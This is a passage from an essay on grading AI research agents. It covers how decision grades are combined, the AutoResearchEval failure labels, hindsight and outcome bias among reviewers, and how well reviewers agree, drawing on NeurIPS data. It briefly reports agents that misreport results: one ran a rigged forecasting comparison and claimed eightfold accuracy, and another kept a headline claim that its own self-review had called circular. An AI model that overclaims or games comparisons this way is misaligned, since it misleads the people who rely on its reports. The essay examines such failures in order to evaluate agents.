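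The form was designed for papers, so it gives clarity as much space as quality and has no question about how the agent used its budget. A form for whole runs could keep the overall verdict and replace some of the criteria with questions about how the agent used its resources and responded to unfavorable results.

An early example of holistic grading of agents' work came in August 2025 from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. For METR's *Research Update*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects, and staff graded 15 of the submissions by hand to see whether a project could accept the code without substantial extra work. They marked each of five faults as present or absent: broken core function, inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting errors and other code-quality problems. A submission counted as complete only if it had none of these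 faults. Four of the 15 had passed the projects' own automatic tests, but none was complete.

METR's staff also estimated how long a person would need to make each submission acceptable. The average was 42 minutes, though METR calls these estimates very rough. The same approach would work well for research, because experts can estimate how many days it would take to rescue a project, and that estimate distinguishes a bad plot from a bad experiment.

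An all-or-nothing verdict is sensitive to small differences of opinion. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects decided whether to accept proposed code changes, gave a main reason for each rejection and estimated how close each change was to being acceptable. The changes included 47 written by humans that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these, although they rated them on average about 90% of the way to being acceptable. A percentage or a repair time can record that a rejected change was nearly acceptable.

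### Combining the grades

Suppose a second agent works on the question about document order. It picks a modest hypothesis, trains five pairs of models and correctly takes the result as a hint that sorted documents speed up early learning. For the main experiment, it tunes the learning rate for the sorted documents but leaves the shuffled ones on the default setting. That comparison uses 150 of the 200 processor-hours, and the agent then stops with its budget nearly spent. The reviewer scores these five decisions 4, 4, 4, 1 and 4, in order.

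Nobody can tell whether the order or the tuning caused any gap the main experiment finds, and there isn't enough budget left to run it again. Yet the mean score is 3.4, which sounds like a decent project. Real agents also run confounded comparisons. Fei and colleagues describe a forecasting run in which the agent gave its preferred model recent values of the quantity being predicted, withheld them from the rival model, and then reported that its model was eight times as accurate.

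An importance-weighted mean is the obvious repair. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a set of research questions whose criteria carry weights from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (core findings). The score is the sum of each weight times its grade, divided by the sum of the weights. With weights of 2, 1, 2, 3 and 1 for the five decisions, the second agent gets

(2×4 + 1×4 + 2×4 + 3×1 + 1×4) / 9 = 27 / 9 = 3.0.

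Giving the fatal decision more weight hardly helps. With a weight of 3 on that decision and 1 on each of the others, the score is still 2.7. The fatal decision would need a weight of 8 to bring the score down to 2.0.

The next table compares the second agent's run with two other possible runs. In one, the only bad grade is for a first test that was too small, which did no lasting harm. In the other, every decision is mediocre. The overall impressions are guesses at what a reader of the whole run would give.

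| Score | Fatal main experiment (4, 4, 4, 1, 4) | Harmless slip (4, 1, 4, 4, 4) | Mediocre throughout (3, 3, 3, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Importance-weighted mean | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Overall impression | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The ruined project and the one with a harmless slip have the same mean grade, which is higher than the mediocre project's. The mean also depends on how many easy decisions the markers include. Adding ten routine choices, each graded 4, raises the ruined project's mean to 3.8.

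The minimum has the opposite problem. METR's 2025 rule is in effect a minimum, since one fault is enough to fail a submission. That suits code that a project will either accept or send back, but it treats small faults the same as serious ones, and it penalizes long runs. If each decision has a 5% chance of getting a 1, a run with five decisions has a 23% chance of scoring 1 overall, and a run with 15 decisions has a 54% chance. The minimum also depends on a single grade, so one harsh or careless reviewer can give a whole run a low score.

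Weighted averages have a longer history in grading how well agents replicate papers. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Its designers wrote a rubric for each paper with one of that paper's authors. Each rubric is a tree. The root is the claim that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions, the branches divide this into smaller results, and the leaves are requirements that a judge marks as pass or fail. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, and each node above the leaves is scored as the weighted average of the nodes directly below it. The designers kept splitting requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes, and each rubric took several weeks to write.

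Averaging makes sense for replication because the published paper fixes what the agent has to reproduce, and an agent that reproduces half the results has done something useful. Starace and colleagues also built the trees so that satisfying all of a node's children satisfies the parent. Decisions in open-ended research don't add up this way, because a worthless main experiment removes most of the value of the good choices that led to it. Nobody can write the full tree in advance either, because the right requirements depend on what the agent finds.

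A cap deals with the second agent better than any weight does. Before grading starts, someone other than the graders marks which decisions are critical, judging by how much budget each one commits and how hard it would be to reverse. The run's score is the weighted mean, but it can't be more than one point above the lowest grade on a critical decision. If the main experiment is the only critical decision, the three runs in the table get 2.0, 3.7 and 3.0, in line with the overall impressions. The one-point allowance is arbitrary, but readers can see it and dispute it. Setting the weights and critical decisions before grading matters more, because reviewers who choose them afterwards will tend to give the most weight to whatever went wrong.

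### The labels in AutoResearchEval

The August 2026 study by Fei and colleagues is the largest attempt to grade the process of agents' research, rather than just the result. In their collection, AutoResearchEval, eight combinations of model and agent software each attempted 100 tasks from seven scientific fields, producing 800 runs that averaged 92 steps. Experts read complete runs, including the code and data, without a checklist and wrote down every failure they saw. They grouped these failures, then split and merged the groups until further reading turned up nothing new. This produced 45 failure patterns. Each is assigned to a stage of research, or to a set that spans stages, and to one of four root causes: claims that don't match the evidence, shallow thinking and failure to adapt, shortcuts and overclaiming, and engineering faults.

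Three experts then independently labelled a sample of 50 runs against the full list. They went through five rounds, revising the categories after disagreements, and reached a kappa of 0.85 in the last round (presumably an average over pairs of raters). An AI grader, which the researchers checked against the experts' labels, labelled all 800 runs.

The three people who reached that 0.85 had worked on the categories together, so new raters would probably agree less. Each revision settles disagreements about particular runs in the sample, so the definitions come to fit those runs better than others. The experts also learn one another's unwritten standards, such as how much overstatement counts as overclaiming. And the team stopped revising once the experts agreed, so the last round was bound to show high agreement.

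Suppose the experts agree on 70% of labels in round one and then write a rule to settle each remaining case. When they label the same runs again, they agree on everything. If half of the new rules also work on runs they haven't seen, the same experts would agree on 85% of labels there. To find out how well the categories work for other people, the team would have to stop changing the definitions and have new raters label new runs.

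In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), two annotators practised on a separate sample before labelling the main one, and then agreed with a kappa of 0.86. Their task was much easier than grading research judgment, though, because they were checking whether a known, planted fault was present in one version of a record and absent from the other.

Fei and colleagues acknowledge that agreement differs between kinds of failure. An expert can check whether the code contains the method a report describes, but to say that an agent stuck to one hypothesis for too long, the expert has to judge what else it should have thought of. Fei and colleagues therefore treat their figures for shallow thinking and failure to adapt as less certain, but the paper gives no separate kappa for this group. Unfortunately, this group is also the closest to research judgment. It contains getting stuck in one frame, stopping too early,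 tuning details instead of widening the search, and persisting with a dead end.

The AI grader's labels suggest how uncertain some of these failures are. It labeled getting stuck in one frame as an established failure in 184 runs and as a qualified one in 309. It labeled circular validation as established in 552 runs and as qualified in 16. Crashes and numerical errors were split about evenly between the two labels even though they leave files behind, so the uncertainty isn't limited to failures of thinking.

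One of the study's case studies shows how debatable such a label can be. An agent had six sub-problems to solve, and its score was the average improvement over a reference method. After four attempts, five of the sub-problems scored between −2.38 and +0.93, and the sixth scored −12.1. The agent named the sixth as the one that mattered, tried once more, concluded that the data were too limited, and went back to a sub-problem where it already beat the reference method. It raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79, which improved the average by 0.07, the same gain that an improvement of about 3% on the sixth would have produced.

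Fei and colleagues call this misallocated effort, and given those numbers, most reviewers would probably agree. But if the data really were too limited, moving on was sensible, and an expert in that kind of problem might say so. They classify the case under missing baselines and ablations, which doesn't describe what happened.

The pattern counts are also a poor overall grade. The average run showed about 16 of the 45 failures, and the averages for the eight systems ranged only from 14 to 18. Counting failures gives a missing confidence interval the same weight as a meaningless main experiment, and it gives no credit for good decisions.

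### Tidy procedure and hidden reasons

The best argument for grading single decisions is that it finds faults that a good overall score hides. In one chemistry run, Claude Opus 4.8 reported an energy difference of 2.0 in the main case and exactly 0.0 in a control. The agent wrote in its self-review that the control was zero by construction and that the contrast was partly circular, but it kept its headline claim. The benchmark gave the run full marks. A reviewer grading how the agent responded to its own self-review could hardly have missed the problem. Developers could also learn from that grade what to fix, which they could not learn from an overall score of 1.0, or even 0.3.

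Graders may reward procedure rather than good judgment. An agent can list three alternatives before every choice, estimate the resources each needs and still choose badly, while a good researcher may skip these steps because the answer is obvious. Fei and colleagues have a category for work that is honest but hollow. In their example, Claude Sonnet 5 simulated 400 farmers over 12 seasons, repeated the simulation 60 times, used suitable statistics and was frank about its limitations. It found that cooperatives include more farmers than private companies do, but this followed directly from numbers the agent had entered, such as how reliably each pays. Most of the individual steps would earn a 4. Of the six questions in the rubric above, only the one about what the test could have shown exposes the flaw, so a reviewer who weights all six equally would still pass the run.

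A reviewer who read the whole run would be more likely to see that it had discovered nothing. But an overall grade of 2 doesn't show whether the reviewer noticed the circular design, disliked the topic or stopped reading halfway. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that AI graders with broad criteria score inconsistently because they read only parts of a report or focus on superficial features. They replaced the broad criteria with 101 specific items, and every report is scored from 1 to 10 on each. A hurried human reviewer could make the same mistakes. A long list of items would help prevent them, but it wouldn't help reviewers catch the hollow simulation, which could score well on many items.

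Using both rubrics is the natural compromise, and some hospital reviewers similarly score each phase of a patient's care and then the care as a whole. Reviewers should judge the overall grade independently rather than calculate it from the decision grades, because a large gap between the two suggests that reviewers missed an important decision or that the weights are wrong. Different people should ideally give the two kinds of grade, because the holistic reviewer has to read the whole log, while the decision-level reviewer should ideally see it only up to the decision in question.

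## How knowing the outcome changes the grade

Reviewers of a finished run usually know how a decision turned out unless they read the log only up to that point, and this knowledge can distort their grades in two ways. Suppose the agent tries the best hypothesis available, which has a 30% chance of being right, and it is wrong. A reviewer who now thinks that anyone could have seen this coming shows hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe it as the feeling of having known it all along, which can involve distorted memory as well as a changed belief about how likely the event was. Another reviewer shows outcome bias by accepting the 30% figure, agreeing that the agent had nothing better to try, and still marking the decision down because it failed. The two biases often occur together, but a remedy for one may not reduce the other.

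### The founding experiments

Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes without knowing which had occurred. Four other groups also estimated these probabilities, but their text ended with a sentence that reported one of the outcomes as true. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four reported outcomes were false.

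In all 24 comparisons, which covered four events, students who believed an outcome had happened rated it as more probable, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one group of English speakers, students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The description mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British won rated this fact's relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while students who read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.1. Something similar could easily happen with a log in which an agent writes "only one seed so far". The note looks like a warning the agent ignored if its finding later fails to hold up, but like routine caution if the finding holds.

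In two further experiments, Fischhoff found that people who knew the outcome overestimated what they would have known without it, and what other people had known without it. Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to be enough. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, a 2025 look back at the 1975 paper, attributes the bias to people not realizing how much an event has changed their view of the world.

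Later evidence supports a modest effect. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Direct replications of the 1975 paper have had mixed results. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists a success from 2021 with 890 participants and two failures, from 2024 and 2025.

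Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, isolated outcome bias by telling people the odds. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One decision was to perform a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, the version with the good outcome scored 0.70 higher. Near the end, the researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but still showed the bias.

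The students might have suspected that the physician knew something the text left out. A later experiment dealt with this by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the person choosing could know nothing useful beyond the stated odds. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. People rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30.

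In the last experiment, the outcome influenced students more than evidence about the quality of the decisions did. Each of 111 students imagined a classmate choosing decks of cards for both of them. Both would win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck has few red cards. The classmate who lost both draws had therefore decided better than the classmate who won both. But after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

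Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people recruited online. Each person saw only one ending, as a log reviewer normally does. The physician's decision received an average rating of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations. Part of this gap may reflect a different standard rather than a mistake, because most participants said outcomes should count. Among the 44 who said outcomes should not count, the gap for physicians and patients together was a smaller 0.64 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 1.08. No group rated the decision without an ending, so the study can't show whether success raised the grades or failure lowered them. The participants weren't specialists, though researchers have found similar effects among physicians and investors.

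### When the ending is fair evidence

The outcome can be evidence of what the decision-maker knew, so Baron and Hershey don't argue that a reviewer should always ignore it. If an agent's reasoning is hidden and an odd-looking choice works, the agent may have had a good reason for it. Hershey and Baron (1992) returned to when such inferences are justified in *Judgment by outcomes*. Lipshitz (1995), in a reply with the same title, summarizes their criticism as saying that research had failed to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias. He objected that their argument was a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning that since good decisions bring good results, a good result must come from a good decision. This reasoning is invalid as a deduction, but a good result does count in a decision's favour if sound decisions succeed more often than unsound ones,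 and what matters is how much it counts.

Suppose that, before hearing the outcome, a reviewer thinks a decision is 50% likely to be sound. In this kind of research, sound decisions succeed 40% of the time and unsound ones 20%. After a failure, the probability that the decision was sound is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 43%.

After a success, it is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.20 / 0.30 ≈ 67%.

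A failure says little here because most sound decisions also fail.

The outcome effect is the mean grade reviewers give a decision when it ends well minus the mean grade they give the same decision when it ends badly. If a sound decision deserves a 4 and an unsound one a 2, the expected grade is 3.33 after a success and 2.86 after a failure, so a fair outcome effect is about 0.5 points. If reviewers' grades differ by 1.5 points, about 1 point of that is bias.

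Half a point is also too much for a reviewer who has read the log. If the reviewer is already 90% confident from the log that the decision was sound, the probability rises to 95% after a success and falls to 87% after a failure, and the fair effect shrinks to 0.15 points. When the log contains everything the agent knew and the reviewer can work out the odds from it, the fair effect is zero, as it was with the roulette wheel.

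Some failures are much stronger evidence of a bad decision than others. Suppose a training job crashes because it needs more memory than the machine has. If sound decisions end this way 2% of the time and unsound ones 20%, the crash lowers the probability that the decision was sound from 50% to 9%. Even then, the reviewer should go back through the log and look for what the agent could have checked. The grade can then depend on whether the agent skipped an obvious check, which is better evidence than the crash.

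### How the ending gets into a log review

Reviewers usually start with the paper because it is short and summarizes the project, so they learn the outcome from the abstract before they read the log. The artifacts folder also contains later results, and notes the agent started on the first day may include corrections it made on the fourth. Searching the log for "seed" or "learning rate" returns passages from every stage of the run.

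The agent's write-up also makes the research look more orderly than it was. In the invented run about document order, the agent might write that a preliminary experiment ruled out an effect on final accuracy. A reviewer who has read this will probably see the decision at hour 10 as a planned step, when the agent had actually misread a single noisy comparison.

Suppose a large study later finds either that easy-first order raises accuracy by three points, so the agent threw away a real discovery, or that order makes no difference, so the agent was right. The decision at hour 10 deserves a grade of 1 in both cases because it rests on the same weak evidence. But reviewers who knew the second result would probably be less harsh than those who knew the first.

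The best-qualified reviewers often know the outcome without reading the paper, as Africa and Nguyen largely did in the shadow evaluations, and editing the transcript can't hide it from them. Knowing the outcome doesn't have to bias their judgment, though. Nguyen still faulted an inference whose result matched his own experience.

### Hiding the ending, or varying it

The most direct remedy is to cut off the record at the decision. For the decision at hour 10, the reviewer would get the brief, the log, the files and the budget record as they stood just after the two scores came in, along with the agent's choice. The organisers need copies of the files saved at that hour, since the final versions contain later edits. They also need to cut the record separately for each decision they want graded.

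A reviewer who grades several decisions from one run learns how each turned out while reading the log for the next. Grading the decisions in order and locking each grade before opening the next part of the log largely solves this. It doesn't help when one reviewer grades five agents on the same question, because the ending of the first run suggests how the others will end. *Knowledge Updating in Real-World Estimation* (2023) found that what people learn from an outcome carries over to related estimates and can produce hindsight bias there too. Runs on the same question should therefore go to different reviewers where possible.

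Cutting the log off at a decision point also hides things that a reviewer ought to see. An agent may write at hour 10 that it will come back to a hypothesis later, and only the rest of the log shows whether it did. If it didn't, that failure needs its own decision point, at the moment when the agent clearly should have gone back.

**The reviewer can grade the log twice**, first with its ending removed and again after seeing the ending. The first grade counts, and the difference between the two shows how much the ending moved the reviewer. However, people remember their first answer and stick to it. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, each student saw both endings of a case, with other cases in between. The two ratings were identical in 46% of the pairs, and many students said they had repeated their earlier answer. A small difference may therefore reflect the reviewer's memory of the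 first grade rather than a lack of bias.

Some grade changes are justified. Knowing the outcome may lead the reviewer to a bug that was already visible in the log at hour 5. A simple rule would be to accept a new grade only if the reviewer can cite a line that the agent had seen before it decided.

**Swapping the outcome at random.** An experimenter can give all reviewers the same record up to the decision, then randomly assign half of them a good ending and half a bad one. The outcome effect is the difference between the two groups' mean grades. Because the assignment is random, a large difference is unlikely to come from one group having stricter standards. However, the experimenter has to change everything after the decision to match the fake ending, and a careful reviewer may still notice a result file that doesn't fit. The method also requires deceiving the reviewers, at least until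 the study ends.

The organisers could avoid forging an ending by restarting the agent several times from the same saved state. If some restarts end well and others badly, they can use one real ending of each kind. This is expensive for a project that takes days. If grades have a standard deviation of one point, detecting an outcome effect of half a point with 80% power also takes about 63 reviewers per group for a single decision. Having each reviewer grade ten decisions would reduce that number, but less than tenfold, because each reviewer tends to be consistently harsh or lenient. The method is better suited to a one-time study of how biased reviewers are than to everyday grading.

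Before seeing what happened, a reviewer can write down a forecast of how likely each result is. At hour 6 of the invented run, the reviewer might give the first test a 15% chance of showing a clear gain. If they later say the null result was obvious, they can check that claim against the forecast. Forecasting doesn't reduce outcome bias, because a reviewer can remember giving the decision good odds and still mark it down for failing. It also adds time to the review of every decision, and one forecast isn't enough to tell whether the reviewer forecasts well.

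Having reviewers set out the agent's reasons before they grade may reduce outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which drawing people's attention to the decision-maker's intentions before they judged the decision reduced the bias.

### Anthropic's next-step study

Anthropic's June 2026 comparison of models and researchers shows how knowing the outcome can affect a grade. The sessions, from January to March 2026, involved open-ended problems such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. The models saw only the work before the researcher's detour, while the judge also saw how the session ended. The figures reported earlier are 51% for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview.

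Anthropic says this is not a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgment, because it chose moments when the human had room for improvement. A toy model shows how much that choice alone can change the win rate. Suppose a researcher and an AI model are equally skilled, and each independently proposes a good step half the time. The judge always prefers a good step to a bad one and tosses a coin when the steps are both good or both bad. Over all moments, the AI model wins 50% of the time. Now keep only the moments when the researcher's step was bad. The AI model wins whenever its own step is good, which is half the time, and also wins half of the ties, for a total of 75%. On the moments when the researcher's step was good, it wins only 25%.

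Selection works against the models in the second set, where the researcher's move was already strong and the models won only about 20% of the time. If this figure applies to Mythos Preview and all research moments are like one set or the other, the model would win more than half the time overall only when fewer than about 32% of moments are of the strong kind (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.50). The study doesn't report the real share, and neither set includes ordinary moments, when the researcher's choice was neither a detour nor especially strong.

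Knowing the outcome probably pushed both of the judge's figures further from 50%. In the first set, the judge knew that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so it had no bad result to count against it. In the second set, the judge knew that the researcher's step had led to a good result, and the model's suggestion was again untested. A judge who graded researchers only by how their steps turned out would also prefer the models in the first set and the researchers in the second, even with no insight into research.

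Anthropic describes the second set as a check on judge bias. It rules out a judge that favours the models' suggestions wherever they appear, but it can't rule out one whose verdicts follow the outcome. A second judge could settle this by comparing the same pairs of suggestions with the session cut off at the same point. The difference between the two judges' verdicts would show how much seeing the ending affects the verdict.

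The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments with the same known endings. The increase is about two standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. The chart also marks a "practical ceiling" based on answers by a model that had seen the whole session, so falling short of it isn't a sign of poor judgment.

### Whether grades given before the outcome predict anything

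Hiding the outcome from reviewers removes one source of error, but their grades could still be worthless. One test is whether judgments made in advance agree with what happens later. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) applied this test to research ideas. It started with scores that experts in an earlier study gave to written proposals for new ways of prompting language models, some from human researchers and some from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one proposal, assigned at random within their preferred topics. They spent an average of 103 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Then 58 experts who didn't know where the ideas came from scored the results.

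| Ideas | Criterion (1–10) | Mean before | Mean after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI (24) | Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −0.32 |
| AI (24) | Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |
| AI (24) | Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |
| Human (19) | Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 0.21 |
| Human (19) | Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 |
| Human (19) | Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 |

The early scores barely predicted the later ones, but the samples are small. A correlation of −0.09 among 24 ideas has a 95% interval from about −0.48 to 0.32, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible. Disagreement among reviewers on both occasions would also pull the correlations toward zero.

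The later scores are also an imperfect measure of whether an idea was worth trying. Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the finished projects often relied heavily on the results. A sensible idea that failed by chance would have scored badly, so some of the mismatch is due to luck, and some may be due to outcome bias.

The early reviewers often made the opposite mistake of assuming that the method would work and grading how good the paper would then be. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that a successful version would be worth accepting at any conference. This is little help in deciding whether to spend 100 hours on the idea. A reviewer grading an agent's choice of hypothesis should give separate numbers for the chance and the value of success, then compare them with the resources the work would take.

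Carrying out the ideas also revealed flaws that reviewers had missed in the proposals, such as unsuitable metrics, missing baselines and high computing costs. Reviewers could have found some of these from the start. Reviewers who don't know the outcome can miss such flaws, which is a good reason to let them look again after they learn it.

The AI ideas lost 1.98 points overall after execution, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas, a statistically significant difference. After execution, the human ideas scored higher on every criterion in the table, but with so few projects these differences are not significant. Reviewers who see only an agent's plan may therefore give it too much credit for reading well. It is uncertain how far this holds for today's agents, because the ideas came from a much older model and covered only prompting methods.

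Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested forecasts more directly in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. For 45 pairs of competing methods from published papers, 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, judged which method had done better on most of the benchmarks. They spent about nine minutes on each judgment. The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about what guessing would produce. Counting only the best forecaster on each topic raised accuracy to 60.0%, but this overstates their skill because they were picked by their scores on the same questions.

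Each expert's forecast matched the majority of their group of five 75.1% of the time. Because each person's own vote counts toward the majority, five people tossing coins would match theirs 69% of the time. The experts therefore agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance.

Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding papers. It got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right, only seven more than the experts' majority, but it also got 77% right on the full set of 1,585. Without the training, GPT-4.1 did no better than chance. On 33 pairs made from unpublished projects in the study by Si and colleagues, the trained system got 21 right (63.6%), which is too few to rule out luck. A 2026 follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found that small models with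 similar training can match or beat leading general ones. A forecast from such a system could give reviewers a record of what seemed likely beforehand, provided the system's training data didn't include the outcome.

Both studies cover decisions about which idea to pursue. Experts who can't predict which of two published methods performed better should be slow to fault an agent for choosing a hypothesis that failed. A claim that the failure was foreseeable needs evidence recorded before the result was known. Neither study tested whether experts can judge how an agent interprets a result it already has. That task is easier in one respect, because it requires no forecasting. A reviewer can use the size of the test and the noise to work out whether a gap of 0.2 points supports a conclusion.

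Organisers could test whether such grades predict anything by having reviewers grade agents' decisions from cut transcripts, then giving the same agents new projects with automatic scores. If the grades measure judgment, the agents with higher grades should do better on the new projects, after allowing for differences in coding skill. The test would need many agents and many projects, because a single good or bad result is weak evidence about the decision behind it.

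## How closely machine learning experts agree about research quality

If two reviewers would grade the same decisions quite differently, their grades are unlikely to predict an agent's later performance. The reliability of a reviewer's grades is their expected correlation with a similar reviewer's grades for the same work. If the errors are random, the grades can't correlate with anything else more strongly than the square root of their reliability. A single reviewer's grades at machine learning conferences have a reliability of about 0.3, so the limit is √0.3 ≈ 0.55.

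There is hardly any direct evidence on how well experts agree about decisions in agents' runs. AutoResearchEval's kappa of 0.85 came from three people who had worked on the categories together, and each shadow evaluation had a single grader. The best indirect evidence comes from the NeurIPS conference, which has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees.

### Choosing a statistic

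| What the reviewers produce | Statistic | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Labels such as "sound" and "unsound" | Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa | How often two reviewers match, before and after allowing for chance |
| Grades on an ordered scale, from two reviewers | Weighted kappa | The same, but a large gap counts for more than a small one |
| Grades from many reviewers, with gaps | Krippendorff's alpha | Disagreement about the same item, relative to disagreement between grades picked at random |
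| Numerical scores | Intraclass correlation | The share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the things graded |
| Rankings, or choices between two runs | Pairwise agreement | How often two reviewers put the same run ahead; 50% is chance |

Kappa can be close to zero even when raw agreement is high. Suppose two reviewers each flag three of the same 100 decisions as unsound, with no overlap between their flags. They agree on 94% of the decisions, but chance alone would give 0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 94.2%, so kappa is about −0.03.

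Ordinary kappa treats any difference between two grades as a complete disagreement, which throws away information on a five-point scale. Weighted kappa usually squares the gap between the grades:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed mean squared gap) / (mean squared gap expected by chance)

Suppose two reviewers each use all five grades equally often and match exactly on 60% of decisions. Ordinary kappa is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5, however far apart their grades are on the other 40%. If those grades differ by one point, the mean squared gap is 0.4. The gap expected by chance is 4, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4 / 4 = 0.9. If they differ by three points, the mean squared gap is 3.6 and weighted kappa is 0.1.

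Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works for any number of reviewers. If five reviewers grade different but overlapping parts of a run, alpha can use every decision that at least two of them graded.

The intraclass correlation can either count differences in reviewers' general harshness as error or leave them out. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) split the variance of about 6,000 review scores from NeurIPS 2014 into 1.28 for differences between papers, 0.24 for reviewers' general harshness, and 1.27 for individual opinions about particular papers. The intraclass correlation is 1.28 / 2.79 ≈ 0.46 if harshness counts as error and 1.28 / 2.55 ≈ 0.50 if it is left out. Harshness should count when different runs go to different reviewers, because a run can then score poorly just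 because its reviewer is harsh.

*Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026), a study of how astronomers rate proposals for telescope time, uses pairwise agreement. If scores follow a normal distribution, a reliability of 0.3 corresponds to pairwise agreement of about 60%, well below the 77% that TASTE estimated for AI safety proposals.

The same reviewers can appear to agree closely or only weakly, depending on the statistic. In *DeepInstructor* (2026), 80.25% of 112,001 pairs of reviewers scored the same paper within two points of each other, but the rank correlation between their scores was only 0.18. The high percentage may say little about agreement, because if most papers get middling scores, reviewers who had read two different papers would often score within two points of each other too. *DeepInstructor* instead treats the low correlation as a failing of the statistic.

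### The two NeurIPS experiments

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the programme chairs of NeurIPS 2014, picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and split the reviewers randomly into two groups. Both groups reviewed those papers in full, with at least three reviewers per paper and a written reply from the authors. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat in 2021. The organisers gave each selected paper two separate sets of reviewers and area chairs (the senior reviewers who recommend decisions) without telling them that the paper had a duplicate.

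| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two reviews of the full process | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees split | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49% | 51% |
| Kappa for accept or reject, from the counts | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Correlation between the committees' mean scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

About half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had run its review again. Committees choosing papers at random at the 2021 acceptance rate would have replaced 77% of them. The 2014 figure is very uncertain because it is based on so few accepted papers. The 2021 count includes 118 papers as agreements, although their authors withdrew them after the first reviews. Without these papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers and kappa falls to about 0.31.

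Raw agreement can be high even when two committees choose few of the same papers. In 2021, two committees selected papers for talks and special mention from the same 882 papers. One picked 29, the other picked 25, and only 3 papers were picked by both. Raw agreement was about 95% because neither committee picked most of the papers, but kappa was 0.08.

Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs and senior area chairs about the papers on which two committees had reached different decisions. In 48% of responses, they said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right.

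Agreement is also weak evidence that the grades are right. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared its scores with citation counts. The correlation was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. Part of the difference may arise because accepted papers cover only the top of the scale, which lowers any correlation. Citations are also a rough measure of quality. If the same pattern holds for agent runs, a low grade is more informative than the difference between two high ones.

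### Newer evidence from ICLR

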